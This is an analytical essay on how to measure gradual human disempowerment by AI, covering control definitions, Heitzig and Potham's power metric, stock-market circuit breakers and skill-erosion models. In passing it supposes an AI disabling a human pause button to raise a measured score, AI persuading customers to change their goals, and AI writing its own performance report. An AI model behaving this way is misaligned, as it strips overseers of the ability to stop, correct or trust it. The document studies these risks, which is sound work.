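Control in this sense has four requirements. Suppose a town wants to stop its river from flooding houses. The council must be able to set goals and change them, for example by deciding to let a meadow flood so that a school stays dry. It needs a working control loop, in which someone or something measures the river, decides what to do, moves the floodgates and measures again. It needs enough capacity to cope with the full range of weather, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. Large gates don't provide their full capacity if the software never opens them more than halfway.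 Finally, the goals of everyone involved must be compatible. A contractor who earns more the longer the pumps run has a reason to keep the river high.

An AI system could run the whole loop and make 100 per cent of the decisions about the gates without reducing the council's control, as long as the council can still change the goal and the system pursues it. If the AI is better at the job, the council would have more control than before.

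People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI can make the world harder to manage. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. If a court's experts can examine 100 disputed recordings a month, they keep up when 90 arrive. When 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten every month and amounts to a full year's work after ten years, so the court can no longer reliably do its job.

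The definition is less helpful when people lower their expectations. Chin and colleagues let the context and the people who set a goal determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". If the town gives up on keeping its streets dry and aims only to evacuate everyone in time, it may reach its new goal every year and seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues do count giving up, and swapping productive goals for unproductive ones, as ways to lose control, but someone then has to judge which goals are productive.

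### Counting the goals a person could reach

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) avoid that judgement by counting every goal a person might have. They designed their metric as an objective for AI systems. A system following it would try to increase people's power instead of guessing what they want, because preferences change and are hard to infer.

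The calculation starts with one person and one goal, such as being in Leeds by noon. *V* is the chance that this person would reach the goal if they had it, allowing for what they know, the mistakes they make and how other people behave. The metric then combines the chances for all possible goals:

*X* = *V*₁^ζ + *V*₂^ζ + …

*W* = log₂ *X*

*W* is the person's power in bits. Someone who is sure of reaching whichever of eight goals they pick has an *X* of 8 and a power of 3 bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes reliable options worth more than unreliable ones. With the value of 2 that Heitzig and Potham suggest, two goals that are certain to succeed give an *X* of 2, while four goals that each succeed half the time give an *X* of 1.

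The next step combines people, where *X*₁ is now the first person's total, *X*₂ the second person's, and so on:

*D* = *X*₁^−ξ + *X*₂^−ξ + …

*U* = −*D*^η

*D* adds up people's lack of power, and a system that follows the metric tries to keep *D* low. Heitzig and Potham set ξ (xi) to 1, so each person adds 1/*X*. Someone with one option adds 1, someone with two adds 0.5, and someone with 100 adds 0.01.

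Suppose Anna and Ben have two options each, so *D* is 1. If an AI system leaves Anna with only one option and gives Ben a million, *D* rises slightly above 1, and the change counts as a loss. No gain to Ben can make up for removing Anna's last choice. Heitzig and Potham penalise inequality in this way because they don't want AI to concentrate power in a few hands. If the metric added up everyone's bits, Ben's gain of about 19 bits would outweigh Anna's loss of one.

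The last step adds up *U* over time:

Long-term power = E[*U*₀ + γ*U*₁ + γ²*U*₂ + …]

E stands for the average over possible futures, and γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that gives later moments less weight. The exponent η (eta), which was 1.1 in their experiment, makes a steady level of power better than one that alternates between very weak and very strong years.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can do task A or task B for a person who wants one of them. If the system simply does A, the person can reach only one goal, so *X* is 1 and their power is zero. If the system labels one button A and another B and commits to obeying them, a person who never presses the wrong one has an *X* of 2 and a power of one bit. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess, and each goal has a one-in-two chance. With ζ at 2, *X* is then ½ and power is −1 bit, which is less than the person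 would have with no buttons.

Heitzig and Potham also trained a simple system in a small simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. This result is encouraging, but a society is much more complex than a grid with one person and one door.

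### What changed in 2026

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, derives most of the formulas from explicit principles, so readers who dislike the result can look for the principle they reject. One principle is that power over independent choices should add up, so that someone who chooses a dinner and separately chooses a film has the bits from both. Another is that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power, which is why ζ must be greater than 1.

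Present and long-term power are both in bits in the new version:

*P* = −log₂ *D*

*L* = −log₂ E[(*D*₀^η + γ*D*₁^η + γ²*D*₂^η + …)^ρ]

The new exponent ρ (rho) sets how strongly the metric penalises uncertainty about the future. If ρ is 1 and both formulas use the same probabilities, *L* ranks situations in the same order as the 2025 formula, so the follow-up changes the justification more than the result. The new version also counts a person's current state as a goal they have reached, which keeps individual power from falling below zero.

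The treatment of human behaviour changed more. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham modelled people as expecting the worst that the AI system had not ruled out, which gave the system a reason to make commitments. The 2026 version takes a model of human behaviour as given, so its results depend on how accurate that model is.

The follow-up also shows that when ξ is 1, the metric protects one person's last choice against a gain by one other person, but not against gains by two. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have two options each. If Anna loses her choice while Ben and Carla go up to five options each, *D* falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the change counts as an improvement. Protecting one person's last choice against gains by a million others would require a ξ of about 20. In a large society, how much a minority counts therefore depends largely on ξ.

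### What a count of goals leaves out

Counting goals gives equal weight to important and trivial ones. Suppose a woman can decide whether to have an operation and which of 30 toothpastes to buy, giving her 60 combinations. If the hospital starts deciding for her but the shop doubles its range to 60, she still has 60 combinations, so her measured power is the same. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the result. They suggest that a system could weight goals by an evolving estimate of what people want, but that would bring back some of the guessing they hoped to avoid.

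The metric can also conflict with take-back capacity. A system that followed it would usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would end its help for good. In one of the 2026 calculations, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system would leave the pause button working only if the chance of the person pressing it at each step was below about one in eleven. Above that, disabling the button would increase the person's power as measured by the metric, though most people would probably call it a loss of control.

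Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system allow for some chance that it will stop working or become corrupted. Policies that leave people too dependent on it would then score worse, so the metric would partly reflect people's ability to take back control. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could go wrong.

### A remote control with unlabelled buttons

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns against making formal measures of power the goal of an AI system. In its example, people are given a remote control for the universe, but they do not have much power because nobody has told them what the buttons do.

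The objection applies most directly to a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv named "empowerment" in 2005. As Heitzig and Potham explain, empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow. This is the maximum of I(*a*; *s*′), the information that the resulting state *s*′ carries about the action *a*. Suppose a person has two buttons, one that always turns on a light and one that always starts a fan. Anyone who sees the result can tell which button the person pressed, so the channel carries one bit. Labelling the buttons would not change this, because the measure ignores whether the person knew what would happen.

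*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines POWER as roughly the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted optimally. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "power". But an optimal agent in this framework already knows what each button does, so labeling the buttons doesn't change its POWER.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 metric distinguishes the two cases, giving one bit for labelled buttons and −1 for unlabelled ones. The 2026 version does so only if its model of human behaviour correctly represents what people know. If the model wrongly assumes that everyone has read the manual, the metric will count buttons people don't understand as part of their power.

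Labels alone may not be enough, since people can have more options than they can handle. A commenter on the forum post compares a piano with a programming language for producing sound waves. The piano gives people more power to make music, even though the language can produce any sound. Heitzig and Potham's metric can capture this kind of difference because it allows for mistakes. In a simple model, the number of options that gives a person the most power is (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately they choose. With β at 3 and ζ at 2, power peaks at about 19 options, and adding more would reduce it even though channel capacity would keep rising.

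Chin and colleagues hold that good decisions require a good model of what each action does, and the owner of the remote control doesn't have one. The owner could build one by pressing the buttons and watching what happens, if mistakes do no lasting harm and each button always does the same thing. People learn most new software this way, but it would be a poor way to learn a system that runs a power grid, where a mistake could do lasting harm.

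### Judging by outcomes alone

All of these measures are about what people could do, but on the outcome view what matters is how their lives go. Another commenter on the post asks whether the people in Iain Banks's Culture novels, who have no real power over the AI "Minds", are empowered or pets. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reply that, as long as they live well, it doesn't matter which they are.

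The measures based on goals would distinguish cases that the outcome view treats alike. If good meals arrive whatever people do, Chin and colleagues would not count that as control. People who get whichever meal they ask for would have a good deal of power by Heitzig and Potham's metric, even if machines do all the cooking.

Some philosophers think power matters even when nobody uses it. People who care only about outcomes also have a reason to want human influence, at least until they can trust AI systems to notice mistakes themselves, because someone has to find out whether people's lives are going well and correct what is going wrong. Suppose an AI system runs care homes and treats quiet residents as contented. That mistake may last a few months if residents and their families can complain and change the rules, but it may last for decades if they can't, while the official figures look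 excellent.

### AI systems that serve their users

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think that reliable AI would keep people in charge. If developers learn to build AI systems that do what their users intend and cost little more than systems that don't, people with some wealth could have their own systems invest it and negotiate for them. If a ruthless rival found a good strategy for gaining power, these people's systems could copy it. The critics see no harm in letting AI make the decisions as long as people ultimately control what happens to the proceeds.

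People could also ask for advice before giving anything up. A company director could ask an AI system whether a planned reorganisation would leave her without any real power. If the answer was yes, she could choose another plan. She would only need to want to keep her own position, not to be public-spirited or cooperate with anyone.

The critics concede that power might end up very unequally distributed, and some worry a great deal that a few people could use AI to seize it. They object instead to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control without anyone in particular gaining it.

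People who defend Kulveit and colleagues' argument reply that most AI systems will work for companies and governments, which serve people's interests less than they seem to. A tax office's AI system may do exactly what the office asks while the office gives less and less attention to taxpayers. Institutions also influence their leaders. A minister keeps her job partly by doing what her department and party need, so an AI system that faithfully does what she asks may mostly serve the department and party. If a citizen asks how to reverse this trend, an AI system may truthfully answer that it would take radical reform of the government, then decline to help with that reform because the government's rules forbid it.

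Competition can also cause drift. Suppose the hammer manufacturer from the first section has a perfectly loyal AI system. It could warn her that people will lose much of their influence if every company automates, but she would still have to automate or close. Managers who stop to ask for advice may also lose to rivals who let AI decide immediately.

The critics can answer that loyal AI systems would make it easier for manufacturers to reach an agreement. They also argue that rivalry between people mostly moves power from some of them to others, and that nobody has explained why it should end with no one in charge. One of the main points in dispute is therefore how hard it is to reach and enforce agreements, and experience with today's institutions may be a poor guide to that.

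It can also be unclear what serving a user means, because a person's wishes can conflict. A man may want to be well informed but never to hear anything upsetting. An AI system that keeps bad news from him is doing what he asks, but after some years he may know too little to object to anything.

The critics have a good argument that people who own capable AI systems and can instruct them would keep their influence, but the argument is much weaker for everybody else. A loyal AI system can't invest much for someone without capital, and its advice is of limited use to someone who lacks the means to act on it.

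### Where the thresholds would be

If control means setting and reaching goals, there is no single threshold for humanity. Chin and colleagues stress that control depends on who seeks it and at what level, so a delivery company can be in control while its drivers are not. But particular goals can have sharp thresholds. The court lost control of its caseload when recordings passed 100 a month, and it could regain control by hiring more experts. Losing the ability to change goals would probably be harder to reverse, because people could no longer decide to recover whatever else they had lost.

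Heitzig and Potham's formulas contain no critical value, but losing an option raises *D* much more when a person has few left. With ξ at 1, going from 100 options to 99 raises *D* by about 0.0001, and going from two to one raises it by 0.5, roughly 5,000 times as much. Someone could therefore lose options one at a time and suffer most of the harm at the end. Long-term power can also fall before present power does. If a city signs a contract today that will leave it with no choice of supplier in ten years, *L* falls today, as long as the model used to calculate it predicts this correctly.

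If AI systems reliably serve their users, delegation alone never crosses a threshold. The outcome then depends on whether keeping them reliable is a one-time or a yearly cost. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and only one insists on AI systems that serve people. If this requirement costs the group 10 per cent of its wealth once, and both groups then grow at the same rate, its share falls from 50 per cent to about 47 and stays there. If its wealth instead grows at 8 per cent a year while the other group's grows at 10, its share falls to about 29 per cent after 50 years and 14 per cent after a century, without a sudden drop. A sudden drop is more likely if many people rely on the same model and a faulty update makes it stop serving them.

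On the outcome view, a threshold is a point where a small further change makes people's lives much worse, or worse for a long time. In the city with the AI dispatch centre, someone who watched only outcomes would see nothing wrong until patients came to harm. By then, the last people who knew how to run the centre might have retired.

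## Which measure tracks the harm

Whether the city lost anything when its last human dispatchers retired depends on what counts as harm. If ambulances start to arrive late, patients have worse outcomes. If the AI's supplier can now charge whatever it likes, it has unchecked power over the city, even in years when the price is fair. If nobody can ever run the service without AI again, the city has permanently lost the ability to change course, even if its ambulances arrive on time for decades.

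Any of these harms can occur without the others, so a measure that tracks one may miss the rest. The philosopher Adam Bales makes a similar division in a 2024 paper. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, people can suffer domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over them; incapacitation, in which AI undermines their power to get desirable things; or disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. Only disenfranchisement is mainly about who makes the decisions.

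Choosing between the harms also takes a moral judgement. *Power and Luck* (2012) examines whether power can be a purely analytical concept, which people with different ethical and political views could all use to describe the same society. People with different views can agree that software places 60 per cent of the orders on a stock exchange, but to agree that the exchange's owner has unchecked power, they must share some view of which checks an owner ought to face. The measures that are easiest to agree on therefore tend to track the harm least closely.

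### Power that nobody exercises

The political philosopher Peter Morriss distinguished having power from exercising it in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). A football referee who shows no red cards still has the power to send players off, and they tackle more carefully because of it. Abizadeh lists Robert Dahl and Herbert Simon among the writers who held instead that power must operate through actions. A count of decisions has the same limitation, since it includes only decisions that somebody made, and so it would miss the referee's effect on the players.

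Morriss also warned against equating power with the resources that provide it, such as money or trained staff, a mistake he called the vehicle fallacy. The political scientist Keith Dowding disputes that this is always a fallacy, because resources can be a good guide to power if they are measured relative to what others have. Someone with £500,000 can buy a house at auction if the other bidders have £400,000 each, but not if they have £600,000. Likewise, people can be outbid for land and energy even as their wealth grows, if the wealth of the companies bidding against them grows faster.

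Ability, which is what people could do in suitable conditions, differs from what Morriss called ableness, which is what they can do as things stand. A retired dispatcher has the ability to run an emergency centre, but she lacks the ableness if the centre has removed its radios or a guard won't let her in.

In the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over whether it does, even if it never interferes. Suppose two tenants pay the same rent for identical flats, but one has a five-year lease and the other can be evicted at a day's notice. The landlord never troubles either of them, but the second tenant still laughs at his jokes and puts off asking him to mend the boiler for fear of eviction.

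In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagines people delegating more and more to tools owned by the two leading AI companies, which would increase those companies' de facto influence. The companies might never misuse that influence. Domination in Bales's sense would not yet have begun, because nobody would be actively exercising power, but domination in Pettit's sense would have begun if nothing but goodwill restrained the companies.

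Pettit's account is hard to turn into a number because anyone measuring domination has to decide how organised a group must be before its power counts. Any ten neighbours could burn down a house if they all agreed to, but it would be odd to say that they dominate the owner. Anyone applying the account to AI also has to decide whether an AI system can dominate people or whether the power belongs to the company that runs it.

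The count of decisions can miss all three harms. Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of the decisions in each of four towns' benefits offices. In the first, the software is poor and claimants go without money they are owed. The second has good software, but the supplier can change the rules overnight without telling anyone. The third has good software and a strict contract, but nobody left who knows benefits law. The fourth has none of these problems, yet AI's share of decisions is the same in all four.

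*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, similarly concludes that when individuals defer to an AI, this is neither a problem in itself nor a sign that they have lost power. It also describes how harm could occur while people still take part in every decision. If people working with AI assistants produce work that reflects human values less well, but do it faster than people working alone, they could win most of the business. Much of the economy would drift away from what people value before any AI system competed with them on its own.

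### Markets where machines place most of the orders

Stock markets are a good test of these measures because people delegated most of the trading years ago. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites estimates from 2022 that algorithms accounted for about 60–73 per cent of trading volume in American shares and 40–50 per cent in European ones. According to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), 17.42 billion American shares changed hands on an average day in July 2026. If the proportion has not changed, algorithms were involved in trading roughly 10 to 13 billion of those shares. Many of these algorithms follow fixed rules and are not AI in any strong sense, but their users have still delegated the decisions to them.

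On 6 May 2010, this arrangement went badly wrong. The staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the report traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The trader used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as others traded more. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 4,500 in the next.

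The price of the E-Mini fell by 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then began to return and the price steadied. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point, then recovered much of the loss, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

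CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, credits the pause with giving people time to enter, change and cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, and one crash isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the regulators describe the same sequence of events.

Software paused trading automatically, under a rule that people had written beforehand. A count of decisions would include the pause in the machines' total, although it was probably the most useful effect of human influence that afternoon.

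*Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the current American rules. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, all share trading halts for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent triggers another 15-minute halt. Neither rule applies from 3.25 p.m., but a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* counts five market-wide halts, one in 1997 and four in March 2020. None occurred during the crash of 2010.

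The American rule also does nothing about a slow decline. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent that Friday and 8.6 per cent over the week. Because the rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close, the index could lose 2 per cent every day for a month without triggering a halt. This may be tolerable for share prices, which ought to be free to fall, but a safeguard against gradual disempowerment that worked the same way would be useless.

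Korea's exchange uses its powers much more often. On 29 July 2026 it halted trading for 20 minutes after its main index, the KOSPI, fell by more than 8 per cent. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that this was the eighth such halt of the year. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes another on 15 October. The halt gave people time to think, but prices recovered little, and the index closed 7.57 per cent down that day.

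Stopping computer-driven trading is easier than replacing it with human trading. A circuit breaker halts both. Korea also has a "sidecar", which suspends some computer-driven trading while ordinary trading continues, as UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) explains. Thailand's exchange went further on 4 March 2026, when, after an 8 per cent fall and a short halt, it asked its members to stop sending computer-generated orders until the market closed, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026). A broker with no human traders could not have complied and kept trading.

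American markets would fail the restoration-time test if people had to restore the present volume, because they could hardly handle 10 billion shares a day by hand. The markets would do much better if people had to restore only essential trades, since a market can close for a day with tolerable disruption while people sort out a problem. Exchanges also have clear authority to stop trading. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that American futures exchanges can halt trading to keep markets fair and orderly, and that the rules generally don't limit how long a halt can last. Investors no longer make most of the decisions, but they still have a good deal of control, mainly through exchanges and regulators.

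### Pensioners

British pensioners' experience suggests that people can have influence even when others don't need their work. Most pensioners can't go on strike, because they have stopped working. Yet in June 2025 the British government restored a winter heating payment to about nine million pensioners, less than a year after taking it away from most of them. The cut had been very unpopular, and the governing party had just done badly in local elections.

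Pensioners can vote, and in Britain they do so more reliably than young people. They also have allies among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that treats pensioners badly worries people who are still paying taxes. Many pensioners own their homes and have pensions that a court would enforce. If leverage includes what a government loses when people withhold their consent, pensioners have plenty of it. They lack only the leverage that comes from labour, the kind AI threatens most directly.

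This offers limited reassurance to people who expect AI to take their jobs, because pensioners have never had to rely on votes alone. Their countries still need the work of most younger citizens, including pensioners' own children who are nurses, tax inspectors and police officers. A government that needed nobody's work might find it much easier to ignore the old along with everyone else. Pensioners show that a group can do without labour leverage when other citizens have some, but no country has yet shown that a whole population can do without it.

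### Where the measures disagree

The last two cases in the comparison, both from earlier, are the office whose staff approve recommendations without reading them and the oil state whose ruler doesn't need most people's taxes.

| Case | Decisions made by people | Bargaining leverage | Take-back capacity | Power to reach goals | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock markets | A minority of trades | Strong for exchanges, weak for a single investor | Strong for stopping, weak for trading by hand | High for most investors | Occasional brief crashes |
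| Pensioners | Nearly all | Weak through work, strong through votes | Not applicable, as they have delegated little to AI | Fairly high | Little while elections work |
| Rubber-stamping office | All on paper, few in practice | Weak | Weak if staff have lost their skills | Depends on the software | Unnoticed errors and an unchecked supplier |
| Oil state | All | Weak, apart from the threat of revolt | Not applicable, as no AI is involved | Higher in Oman than in Equatorial Guinea | Unchecked power, often with worse outcomes |

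Judged by formal decision share alone, the stock markets would be the most worrying case and the oil state the least, which is roughly the reverse of the correct order. Leverage identifies the oil state and the office as worrying, and gives the right answer about pensioners as long as it includes votes. Power to reach goals distinguishes Oman from Equatorial Guinea, but not a secure population from one that happens to have a careful ruler.

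Take-back capacity measures what people lose by delegating, so it doesn't apply to the oil state, whose people may be worse off than anyone else in the table. The oil state shows that a society could have humans perform every function, or be able to take every function back, and still leave most of its members at the mercy of a few.

### When only one measure falls

People need not be harmed if the only thing that falls is their share of decisions. An investor who used to choose when to buy each stock, and now lets an algorithm do it at a better price, has lost nothing she cares about as long as she can give it new instructions or close her account.

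A fall in leverage alone immediately exposes people to someone else's power, unless they have another way to restrain it. Their lives may not get worse for years. If only outcomes matter, the harm is a greater risk of bad treatment later. Pettit would say the people who lost leverage have already lost some of their freedom, like the tenant without a lease.

If only take-back capacity falls, the effects depend on what happens next. If the software never fails and its owner never abuses his position, people lose only an option they would not have used. But they usually can't know this beforehand, so they have still lost something, like a homeowner whose fire insurance lapses in a year without a fire.

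A fall in power to reach goals is harmful almost by definition, since people can no longer get things they want. This measure is the closest of the four to harm, but it is also the least useful as a warning, because the damage has usually begun by the time it falls.

### Warnings and false alarms

The human share of decisions falls first, but it falls in harmless cases too. Suppose 100 organisations hand some work to AI and ten of them lose something they can't rebuild. The share falls in all 100, so an alarm based on it would be right one time in ten. Now suppose each organisation runs a drill to test whether people can take the work back, and the drills catch eight of the ten bad cases but wrongly fail nine of the other 90. Eight of the 17 alarms would be right, or nearly half. These figures are invented, but any alarm that goes off at every delegation will also go off at the harmless ones.

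How often an organisation needs a drill depends on how fast its capacity fades, and little is known about that. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, which would halve it in about eight years. A drill every other year would then catch the decline early enough. However, one of the studies it draws on for this figure reports that people who rely on AI lose 10–15 per cent of their skill a month. At that rate capacity would halve in four to seven months, and an organisation could pass one annual drill and be helpless well before the next.

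Leverage gives little warning because people rarely test it. A government may not learn that it can manage without its dockers until they strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that armed forces, too, could lose control in steps too subtle to notice until they have ceded their authority. It suggests that researchers follow the same institutions over long periods and use methods similar to time-series forecasting, which might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects.

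### Measures as targets

Once a regulator sets a target, the people it regulates have a reason to meet it as easily as possible. Decision share is the easiest of the four measures to manipulate, because it depends so much on what one counts. In 2014 the European Union's markets regulator published a study of high-frequency trading, in which software trades at very high speed. The study covered 100 stocks in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). High-frequency trading made up 24 per cent of the value traded and 58 per cent of orders when the study counted only firms that specialise in it, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. Under a broader definition that included investment banks, it made up 43 and 76 per cent.

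A law that limited high-frequency trading to half of the market would therefore have changed nothing if the limit applied to value, but would have required a large cut if it applied to orders. A firm could also meet a limit on orders by sending fewer, larger ones, without trading less.

Leverage is harder to fake, but trying to maximise it would lead a government to strange policies. Emergency dispatchers have more leverage when nobody else can answer calls, so the government would have to scrap the backup system and forbid neighbouring centres to help. Few people would want to live in a country that any group of workers could bring to a halt. Enough leverage to make rulers listen is worth protecting, but more than that mostly makes society fragile.

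Managers can meet a take-back target by training staff for the drill and little else, or by holding it on a day when their best people are on duty. Surprise drills and an outside examiner who chooses the fault make this harder. The take-back target is better than most because the simplest way to do well in varied, unannounced drills may be to become good at taking the function back.

Setting a target for people's power to reach their goals creates a temptation to change those goals. A company could raise its customers' reported success in getting what they want by offering better products, or by having its AI persuade them to want what it already sells.

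### One more delegation

Suppose a Thai brokerage has eight human traders and replaces them with software one at a time. It needs at least three human traders to serve its clients if the exchange suspends computer-generated orders again.

Each replacement lowers the human share by the same amount, as it did with the hospital's radiologists, so the share gives the manager no reason to stop at any particular trader. The traders' leverage also declines, but that may not matter to the brokerage. If the software gets better prices, each replacement increases clients' power to reach their goals, which gives the manager a reason to replace all eight traders. Only take-back capacity gives her a reason to approve the first five replacements and refuse the sixth.

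She has to know that the number is three and that the remaining traders stay in practice. If several brokerages share a reserve of traders, she can safely replace more of her own. But take-back capacity at least depends on facts she can find out, and the answer can differ from one delegation to the next.

### When a loss is permanent

In an October 2026 preprint, Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. French voters lost most of their influence under Louis Napoleon but regained it after his regime collapsed in 1870, so they met only the first condition. The city without dispatchers has, on a small scale, lost the means of restoring its influence but not the influence itself, because its AI still does whatever the council asks.

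This is a good definition because it doesn't treat every dependence as a catastrophe. It also sets a high standard of evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a low estimated chance of recovery doesn't show that recovery is impossible, and neither does a failure to recover by a particular date. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way to recover will remain unavailable.

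For the same reason, the definition is a poor warning sign. People could confirm that both parts applied only when it was too late to act, and perhaps not even then. In practice, they should watch for the second part before the first. While an AI system still does what people want, they may see little reason to pay for the means of replacing it. If those means disappear during that time, a single change in how the system behaves, or in who controls it, could complete the loss of control.

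"Meaningful" and "realistic" also leave a lot to judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but say that the scale is uncalibrated and leaves open how influence is distributed among people. If twenty owners of AI companies kept full control of the future and everyone else lost theirs, billions of people would have lost their influence, but it is unclear whether humanity would have. The definition is a reasonable account of permanent loss for humanity as a whole, but it can miss cases where a few people dominate most others.

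### Averages and weakest links

An index of human influence would have to combine the measures, and the result would depend heavily on the method. For example, pensioners might score 90 out of 100 for their votes, property and legal rights, but only 10 for labour leverage.

Average: (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) ÷ 4 = 70

Minimum: 10

The average across sources of influence tracks the harm more closely, because one source can make up for another. For example, pensioners do not need the power to strike if they can vote a government out.

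Now suppose the four scores describe what voting requires. Turnout is high, the parties differ and officials count honestly, so each of these scores 90. But the army won't obey the winner, so its obedience scores 10. The average is still 70 and the minimum is still 10, but this time the minimum tracks the harm, as it did for the dispatch centre with forty dispatchers and no radios.

People can replace one way of exerting influence with another, but each way is only as strong as its weakest necessary part. A single formula for both cases would get one of them wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that multiplying factors to estimate risk gives zero if any factor is zero, which is justified only when that factor is necessary.

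Separate ways of exerting influence can also depend on the same weak point. If one AI system did the work of the courts, the police and the electoral office, a fault in it or a hidden instruction to it could disable votes, property and legal rights together. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together when they rely on the same institutions or infrastructure. Anyone reassured by an average should therefore check whether its components depend on the same systems.

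### Skills that people can't put to use

Take-back capacity is probably the best of the four measures for tracking permanent loss, and it is also the most useful for judging a single delegation. The best argument against making it the main measure is that people might keep every skill they need and still never take anything back.

They might not want to. A town with well-trained dispatchers may be content to let AI run its emergency service forever. On Morriss's distinction, this is no loss, because the town still has a power it chooses not to exercise. This is less reassuring if the same AI system also decides which complaints reach the council and writes the annual report on its own performance. The town might then be content because it doesn't know what is going wrong.

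People might also want to take a function back from AI but be unable to act together. Suppose ten hammer manufacturers have replaced their staff with AI. If only one went back to human workers, it would lose £20 million, but if all ten did, each would gain £5 million, perhaps because their former workers would buy hammers again. None will go first, even though each could pass a drill testing whether it can operate without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same problem in a crisis, when a society may still have its equipment, experts and knowledge but be unable to mobilise them.

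People may also lack the standing to act. If a private company runs the dispatch centre under a 15-year contract, its staff might be able to replace the AI within an hour. But residents who want this have no right to order it, and the company may prefer to wait. In Morriss's terms, the town lacks the ableness to replace the AI even though the dispatchers have the ability.

A defender of take-back capacity can reply that a proper test would include all this. The dispatch centre's drill already measured how long it took to find someone with the authority to order the switch, and a broader drill could test whether residents can get the council to act, or whether ten companies can reach an agreement. This seems right, but the broader test would also have to cover elections, courts and unions, so it would measure much of what gives people bargaining leverage.

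A restoration-time test would still have to specify whose capacity it was testing. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's point that control over other people, as in slavery, is not good. A dictator whose engineers could replace his AI police with human officers within an hour would easily pass the test, but this would make his subjects safer only if the officers might refuse to fire on them.

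## Whether erosion is gradual, stepwise or a ratchet

A hospital that loses a little skill each time it delegates a task to AI can stop at any point and keep the skill it has left. If its skill holds up for years and then collapses, it may not be able to stop in time. Few studies have followed AI users for more than a few months, so the case for a collapse rests mainly on formal models.

### Skill and delegation that affect each other

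In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi model a learner who faces a stream of similar tasks, such as a trainee translating contracts. Her skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. Her delegation, *p*, is the fraction of contracts she hands to AI, so it is one person's decision share.

Her skill changes as follows:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

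The first term in the square brackets represents learning. She learns only from the contracts she translates herself, and she learns more when her work has more room to improve. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with how much she delegates and how much skill she has to lose. Δ (delta) sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning, and the factor θ(1 − θ) keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

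Her delegation responds to results:

rate of change of *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θₐ is the AI's skill. The two squared terms measure the errors in her work and in the AI's. She delegates more when her work has more errors than the AI's, and less when it has fewer. κ (kappa) sets how quickly she adjusts.

Suppose first that her employer fixes the share she delegates. Only the first equation then matters, and any skill between 0 and 1 eventually settles at:

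(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With Δ at 2, her long-run skill is 0.67 if she delegates 20 per cent of her contracts, 0.33 if she delegates half and 0.11 if she delegates 80 per cent. The erosion is continuous, with no sudden drop. The first few per cent of contracts she delegates reduce her skill about four times as much as the last few. If the employer cuts delegation from 80 per cent back to 20, her skill returns to 0.67.

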